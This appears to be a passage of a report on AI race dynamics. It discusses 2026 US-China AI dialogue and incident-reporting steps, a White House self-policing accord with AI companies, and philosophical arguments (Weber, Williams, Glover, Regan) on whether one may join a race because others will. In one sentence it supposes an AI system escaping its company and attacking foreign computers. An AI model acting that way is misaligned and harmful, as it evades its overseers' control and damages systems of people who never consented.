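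On 25 September, after President Trump's summit with President Xi Jinping, the United States announced two steps that concern the risks: a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). The next exchange is due by November. China's statement a day later used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

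For now this is only talk too, and neither measure limits how fast either country develops AI. The incident channel could still be worth having. If an AI system escapes from an American company and attacks Chinese computers, officials in Beijing will have to guess whether someone ordered the attack. An explanation through a channel both sides already use could prevent the kind of mistake that Schelling feared from faulty warning systems, though it would not stop a race that both governments wanted.

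On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. These promises are unconditional, no court can enforce them, and none concerns the speed of development. Like Amodei's reviewers, the auditors could matter later if companies had a limit on speed for them to check.

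None of these steps is a conditional commitment. In such a commitment, each company could promise to limit the computing power it spends on automated AI research from the day four named competitors have accepted the same limit and the same inspectors. The limit would lapse if the inspectors found a breach. The two governments could exchange a similar promise.

An offer of this kind would also reveal more about payoffs than any statement made in 2026. The public record suggests that many developers put R above P and usually put S below P, but it contains almost no evidence on whether they put T above R. They could sign a binding conditional offer without settling that question, because signing is a good choice in both games. A company or government that refused would show that it preferred the race or did not believe anyone could enforce the terms. Fermi and Rabi's proposal could have tested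 the Soviet Union in the same way.

### Whether a slowdown protects the leaders

The companies that endorsed a slower pace in September are among those with the most to lose if a rival overtakes them. The Homeland Security News Wire article asks whether their plan is "a safety pause or a strategic retreat", and notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were competing for market dominance before selling shares to the public. An agreement among leading companies to develop more slowly resembles a cartel's agreement to restrict output. The companies would spend less on the next model and earn more from the current one, while newcomers would struggle with rules written for large companies. If R is high for these reasons, the leaders' enthusiasm for a joint slowdown is poor evidence that AI is dangerous.

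The fact that a company would profit from a rule isn't evidence that AI is safe, because the rule may also protect everyone else. It is more useful to ask whom a particular rule would hold back. A limit that applies only at the frontier holds back the leaders and lets smaller competitors catch up. In Gan's model, the agreement eventually ends because the paused leader's margin over a rival that might cheat keeps shrinking. A company that cared only about its position would prefer rules that burden those behind it, such as expensive licences for every developer or limits on who may buy chips. By this test, inspectors at the largest laboratories are easier to defend than export limits, which may have a security purpose but also weaken competitors.

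Some critics doubt that a slowdown would happen, since commercial rivals rarely hold back. This doubt is hard to reconcile with the fear of a cartel. Companies that can keep prices up by watching each other and retaliating against cheats could use the same methods to keep development slow. However, under American competition law, rivals who agree to limit output risk prosecution, whatever their motive. AI companies may therefore need approval to slow down together from a government whose president has rejected the idea.

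## Whether one may join a race because others will

An executive who joins a race he thinks could end in disaster usually explains that others are racing and that staying out would change nothing. Even if this reasoning serves his interests, it may not justify joining, because his haste also endangers people outside the race. Philosophers have examined the same excuse in much smaller cases.

### Weber's two ethics

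In *Politics as Vocation*, a lecture at Munich University, the sociologist Max Weber (1919) contrasted the idealist's ethic of conviction (also translated as "ethic of ultimate ends") with the pragmatist's ethic of responsibility. Someone who follows an ethic of conviction does what is right and leaves the results to God. If things go badly, he blames the world or other people's stupidity. Someone who follows an ethic of responsibility answers for the results he could foresee, and he has to take people as they are when predicting those results. Weber agreed with the philosopher Fichte that such a person has no right to assume people are good.

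Weber thought that a politician, contrary to the biblical command, must resist evil by force, because if he doesn't, he is responsible when evil wins. McMahon made this kind of argument for the hydrogen bomb in 1949.

But the ethic of responsibility doesn't justify racing as easily as a pragmatist might hope. He can foresee that his weapons will frighten his rivals, so he has to answer for a race he provokes as well as for one he loses. If he blames his rivals for forcing him to race, he is doing what Weber despised in the conviction politicians of his day, who held everyone responsible but themselves.

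Idealists need not follow an ethic of conviction. The scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb hoped that an American example would help to limit war. That is a forecast about results, perhaps a poor one, and someone who follows an ethic of responsibility can judge it like any other forecast. Only a person who would renounce the weapon even if he were sure that doing so would do no good follows an ethic of conviction wholly.

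Weber also discussed the rich young man in the gospel, whom Jesus told to give away everything he owned. The command holds whatever other rich people do. A politician will object that this is socially senseless unless everybody does it, and will propose a tax. By the same reasoning, a responsible politician who wants restraint should try to make it binding on everyone. If he joins the race without having tried, he has not done all that this ethic requires.

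### The chemist who expects a replacement

Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism*, imagined George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, is in poor health and can't find work. His wife has had to take a job, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. The older man isn't keen on it either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the post would go to another chemist who has no scruples and would push the research harder.

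The argument that one may join a race because others will has a factual premise, that someone else will do the work at least as harmfully, and a moral premise, that one may do what others would do anyway. Jonathan Glover (1975) examined several such arguments in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He expected most people not to take "someone else will" very seriously as an excuse, but he thought that anyone who judges acts only by their consequences would find it very hard to dispute.

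The older chemist is certain of his facts, but real applicants seldom are. Suppose George would do 7 units of harm in the post and his replacement would do 10. Leaving his family aside, George reduces the expected harm by refusing if the chance that the laboratory finds this replacement is below 70%.

The factual premise is even less secure in a race. George would fill a vacancy, so the laboratory has the same number of chemists whether he accepts or not. But a country that joins a race usually adds a competitor, and its rivals may speed up in response. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that paused alone still cut the risk of catastrophe from 15% to 12%, so a state that races makes disaster more likely, even if it might happen anyway.

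A racer may reply that his own contribution is too small to matter. Glover answered such replies with a story in which a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred baked beans. Each bandit takes one bowl. On the next raid, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, though no single bandit has made a noticeable difference to any of them. Glover concluded that if it takes a hundred such acts to cause a noticeable harm, each act causes a hundredth of it.

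Crediting each participant with a share of the result works less well where there is a sharp threshold. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, described a benefit worth 50 units that requires sixty people. Fifty-nine are already taking part, and the sixtieth, Jones, could produce 1 unit on his own instead. His share of the benefit would be less than 1, so by that measure he should stay out, and the group would lose all 50. A country that could be the seventh to join a treaty that needs seven members is in Jones's position, and it should count the whole effect of joining. Counting the whole effect sometimes favours the racer, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, where one of two firms that are level can't lower the danger by slowing down alone.

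Some utilitarians try to justify a refusal like George's by its remote effects, such as the example it sets. Williams distrusted this argument because he noticed that people accept very improbable effects when these support the respectable answer. George is also too obscure to set much of an example, and other chemists have probably made up their minds already. An act sets a precedent only if others hear of it and whoever does it has some standing. A great power or a leading company meets both conditions, so an effect that Williams could dismiss in George's case may matter a good deal in a race.

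Glover also considered the worry that people who accepted such arguments would use bad versions of them to excuse terrible behaviour. One solution would be to keep the arguments secret from most people. A government can't do this, because it has to give its legislature and scientists a reason for racing, and its rivals will hear that reason too.

### If someone else really would

If George knows for certain that the other chemist will take the post if he declines, whether he may accept it depends on the moral premise. Williams criticised that premise by criticising what he called negative responsibility, the doctrine that people are responsible for bad results they knowingly fail to prevent, even when someone else causes them.

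Williams's second example was Jim, a traveller in South America who comes upon a captain about to execute twenty local people. The captain offers to free the rest if Jim shoots one of them. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. Williams allowed that Jim perhaps ought to accept, but he denied that this was obvious. He also denied that Jim's refusal would *make* Pedro shoot. If the captain told Jim "you leave me with no alternative", he would be lying, "like most who use that phrase". Truman's reported remark that "we have no choice" is open to the same objection, because he did have a choice, even if he chose rightly.

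Williams's own view drew on the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what he does. He thought that a person who must drop his deepest commitments whenever other people's plans make that useful loses his integrity. Critics answer that someone who refuses to drop them cares more about his own innocence than about victims. Williams took this charge seriously but did not think it settled anything. To accept it, George would have to treat his revulsion as just an unpleasant feeling, which weighs little against the harm at stake. But George takes his revulsion as a sign that the work is wrong, and calling him squeamish doesn't show that he is mistaken.

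This defence suits George better than it suits a head of government. Williams remarked that the captives quite properly have no interest in Jim's integrity, and people who would suffer if their country lost a race have as little interest in their president's. An engineer may refuse to build a weapon because he couldn't live with having built it, but a minister who refuses for that reason alone leaves others to bear the consequences of protecting his peace of mind.

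On the other hand, a minister who decides to race imposes risks on people in countries outside the race, who never agreed to bear them. "Our rival would have endangered you anyway" is a poor answer to these people if a second racer adds to the danger.

### Treating one's own failure as a fact

George's excuse concerns another person's conduct, but a group that calls a race inevitable often includes itself in the forecast. A company may argue, for example, that it must keep up because the industry is going to race. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made a philosophical puzzle about forecasts of one's own behaviour famous in 1986.

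Suppose an editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and the best thing he can do is accept and write the review, which would be worth 10. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, although he could. That would be the worst result, worth 0. If he declines, the editor will find a less expert reviewer, which would be worth 6.

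*Actualists* hold that he should decline, because he must take into account what he would do after accepting, and so accepting leads to 0. *Possibilists* hold that he should accept, because accepting and writing is the best course open to him and he can't escape a duty by pointing out that he won't perform it. According to Cohen's *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, the debate arose from an argument that utilitarianism is incoherent. The difficulty in this example is that the best course includes accepting, yet accepting leads to a worse result than declining.

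Both answers have problems. If the professor follows the possibilists' advice and accepts, nobody reviews the book. Actualism seems too lenient in a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019). You could attend an ex-partner's wedding and be pleasant, but if you went, you would freely decide to get drunk and ruin it. You may do less harm by staying away, but it is odd to conclude that you have no duty to go and behave well when only your own choice prevents it.

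Another answer is *securitism*, which Cohen also discusses. On this view, what a person should do depends on what he can ensure by what he intends now. If a firm resolution today would lead the professor to write the review, he should make it and accept. *Probabilism* assumes that a free choice requires an open future, so what the professor would do is not yet settled. If he can speak only of chances, then with these values he should accept once the chance that he will write the review is above 60%.

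Actualists and possibilists disagree about whether to take one's own future free choices as given. Both can take a rival's conduct as given if they have evidence for it, so the pragmatist needs actualism only when the forecast includes his own conduct. Suppose one of two competing companies argues, "There is going to be a race, so we had better win it." If there will be a race only because this company has decided to take part, the forecast gives it no reason for that decision. It has to ask what its competitor would do if it held back.

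Actualism is more persuasive when someone else on one's own side will make the later choice. A cabinet may expect its successors to break a treaty. If a broken treaty is worse than none, the cabinet can reasonably refuse to sign, because its successors are in effect other people. It can't use the same excuse for a decision it will make itself next month. Before refusing, it should also do what it can to bind its successors, for example by admitting inspectors whom a later cabinet would find hard to expel.

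An industry can also be like the professor. When its members say "we can't stop", they may mean only that they won't. Each may be racing because it correctly expects the others to carry on, even though together they could all stop.

### Two people who both act rightly

Regan built a small example of this problem. Two people, Whiff and Poof, each have a button, and neither can influence the other. The table shows how good each result is for everyone, so Whiff and Poof have no conflict of interest.

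| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff doesn't push** | 0 | 6 |

According to act-utilitarianism, an act is right if nothing else the person could do in the circumstances would have better results. By this standard, both people act rightly if they both push, and also if neither does, because pushing alone would lower the result from 6 to 0. But when neither pushes, the result is 4 less than if both had.

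The loss can occur even when Whiff knows exactly what Poof is doing. Sobel (2010) points out in *Utilitarianism and Cooperation* that Regan considered only theories on which a person's obligations don't depend on his possibly defective beliefs, so mistakes about each other don't explain the loss. Two racers in an assurance game can also know exactly what the other is doing and still incur the loss.

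The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that rational people of goodwill who understood the situation would both push. Regan agreed that in some sense they obviously should, but replied that this doesn't follow from act-utilitarianism, which they satisfy just as well if neither pushes.

The pragmatist's principle can leave people stuck at 6. The idealist's principle, that everybody must do his part in the best plan for everybody, would solve this case. But it would also make Whiff push when Poof refuses to, and the result would be 0.

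Regan wanted a theory whose followers, however many there are, always produce the best results they can as a group, given what everyone else does. He proved that no theory can achieve this if it only tells people which act to perform. It must also require them to make their decisions in a certain way. Under his own theory, cooperative utilitarianism, each person should:

1. be ready to take part in a joint effort;
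2. find out who else is willing and able to do so;
3. find out what the others will do;
4. work out the best plan for the willing, given what the others will do;
5. do his own part in that plan.

If Poof is selfish and won't push, Whiff shouldn't push either, and only Poof has failed. If both are willing and recognise this, both push. In the earlier example of ten countries, where restraint succeeds only if at least seven hold back, seven willing countries should hold back. If only five are willing, they may join the race.

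Regan quotes the philosopher Colin Strang on a lifeboat that takes two people to launch. A lone volunteer can only stand and wait, but the least he can do is offer. By this standard, a country that joins a race has done its part if it first asked the others to stop with it and they refused, but not if it never asked.

### Finding out who is willing

One objection is that people may not know who is willing to cooperate. If Whiff and Poof are both willing but each thinks the other is unwilling, neither pushes and they get 6. Regan therefore has each person drop from his list of cooperators anyone who has misjudged the situation or the other cooperators, then work out the plan again, repeating this until nobody left on the list has made a mistake. People who complete this procedure correctly are certain to succeed, but two people who have misjudged each other have not completed it correctly,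 however hard they tried.

Regan admitted that his theory often requires beliefs for which people lack adequate evidence, but replied that act-utilitarians have a similar problem, since they often can't identify the act with the best results. He thought that in practice people could follow a simpler version. They could estimate how many others are willing to cooperate, from experience or a general trust in people, and then do their part in the best plan for a group of that size.

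This advice suits neighbours better than rival governments, which keep secrets and gain by pretending to be willing to cooperate. Regan's cooperators also share a goal, whereas each government mainly wants to protect its own people.

Regan worried about a case in which Poof is willing exactly when Whiff thinks he isn't, so that whatever Whiff believes is false. A self-fulfilling belief creates the opposite problem, because trust and distrust would each turn out to be correct, whichever the government adopts. A government that wants only to believe the truth then has no way to choose between them, and must ask which belief would lead to the better outcome.

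Hayward (2023), in *Doing Our "Best"?*, argues that utilitarian moral reasons are ambiguous, and that one can't separate questions of personal morality from questions of social reform, even in theory. On this view, an engineer should ask both whether to join a project as things stand and what he and others could do to change the conditions that make companies race.

### When the others' conduct is uncertain

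Governments have overestimated their rivals, as with the German atomic bomb, and underestimated them, as with Soviet germ weapons. What a government may do based on a guess about its rival depends partly on whose losses count. With the assurance payoffs used earlier (T = 3, R = 4, P = 2, S = 0), a government that counts only its own people's payoff should hold back if it believes the probability that its rival will hold back is at least 2/3, the belief threshold.

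An impartial utilitarian adds the two sides' payoffs together. The total is 8 if both hold back, 4 if both race, and 3 if only one holds back. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, the expected total is 8p + 3(1 − p) from restraint and 3p + 4(1 − p) from racing. Restraint is at least as good once p reaches 1/6. The table compares these two views with an ethic of conviction that forbids joining a race at all.

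| Chance that the rival holds back | Ethic of conviction | Counting only one's own people | Counting both sides equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Hold back | Race | Race |
| 40% | Hold back | Race | Hold back |
| 80% | Hold back | Hold back | Hold back |

At 40%, two officials who agree about the rival and every payoff can still disagree about whether to race, because one of them also takes the rival's people into account.

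With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used throughout this report (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), an impartial utilitarian should hold back even if the rival is certain to race, because the two sides' payoffs then total 5 instead of 2. Few people would accept that a government should let a rival exploit its citizens because the rival gains more than the citizens lose. But it is also hard to defend giving foreigners no weight at all, especially those in countries that aren't racing.

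Cooperative utilitarianism may permit racing at 10%, but only after a real attempt to find out whether the rival would cooperate. Doubt about the rival does not justify withholding a conditional commitment, because offering one is safe if breaches are detected in time. Weber's responsible politician has the same reason to offer it, because he could have foreseen a race that a safe offer might have prevented.

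George's position is different because he has no rival to make an offer to, and the most he can do is refuse. Weber thought that nobody could prescribe when to follow one ethic and when to follow the other. He was moved by people who feel fully responsible for the consequences of their actions and still reach a point where they say, "Here I stand; I can do no other." A chemist who reaches that point may turn down the post knowing that someone else will take it.
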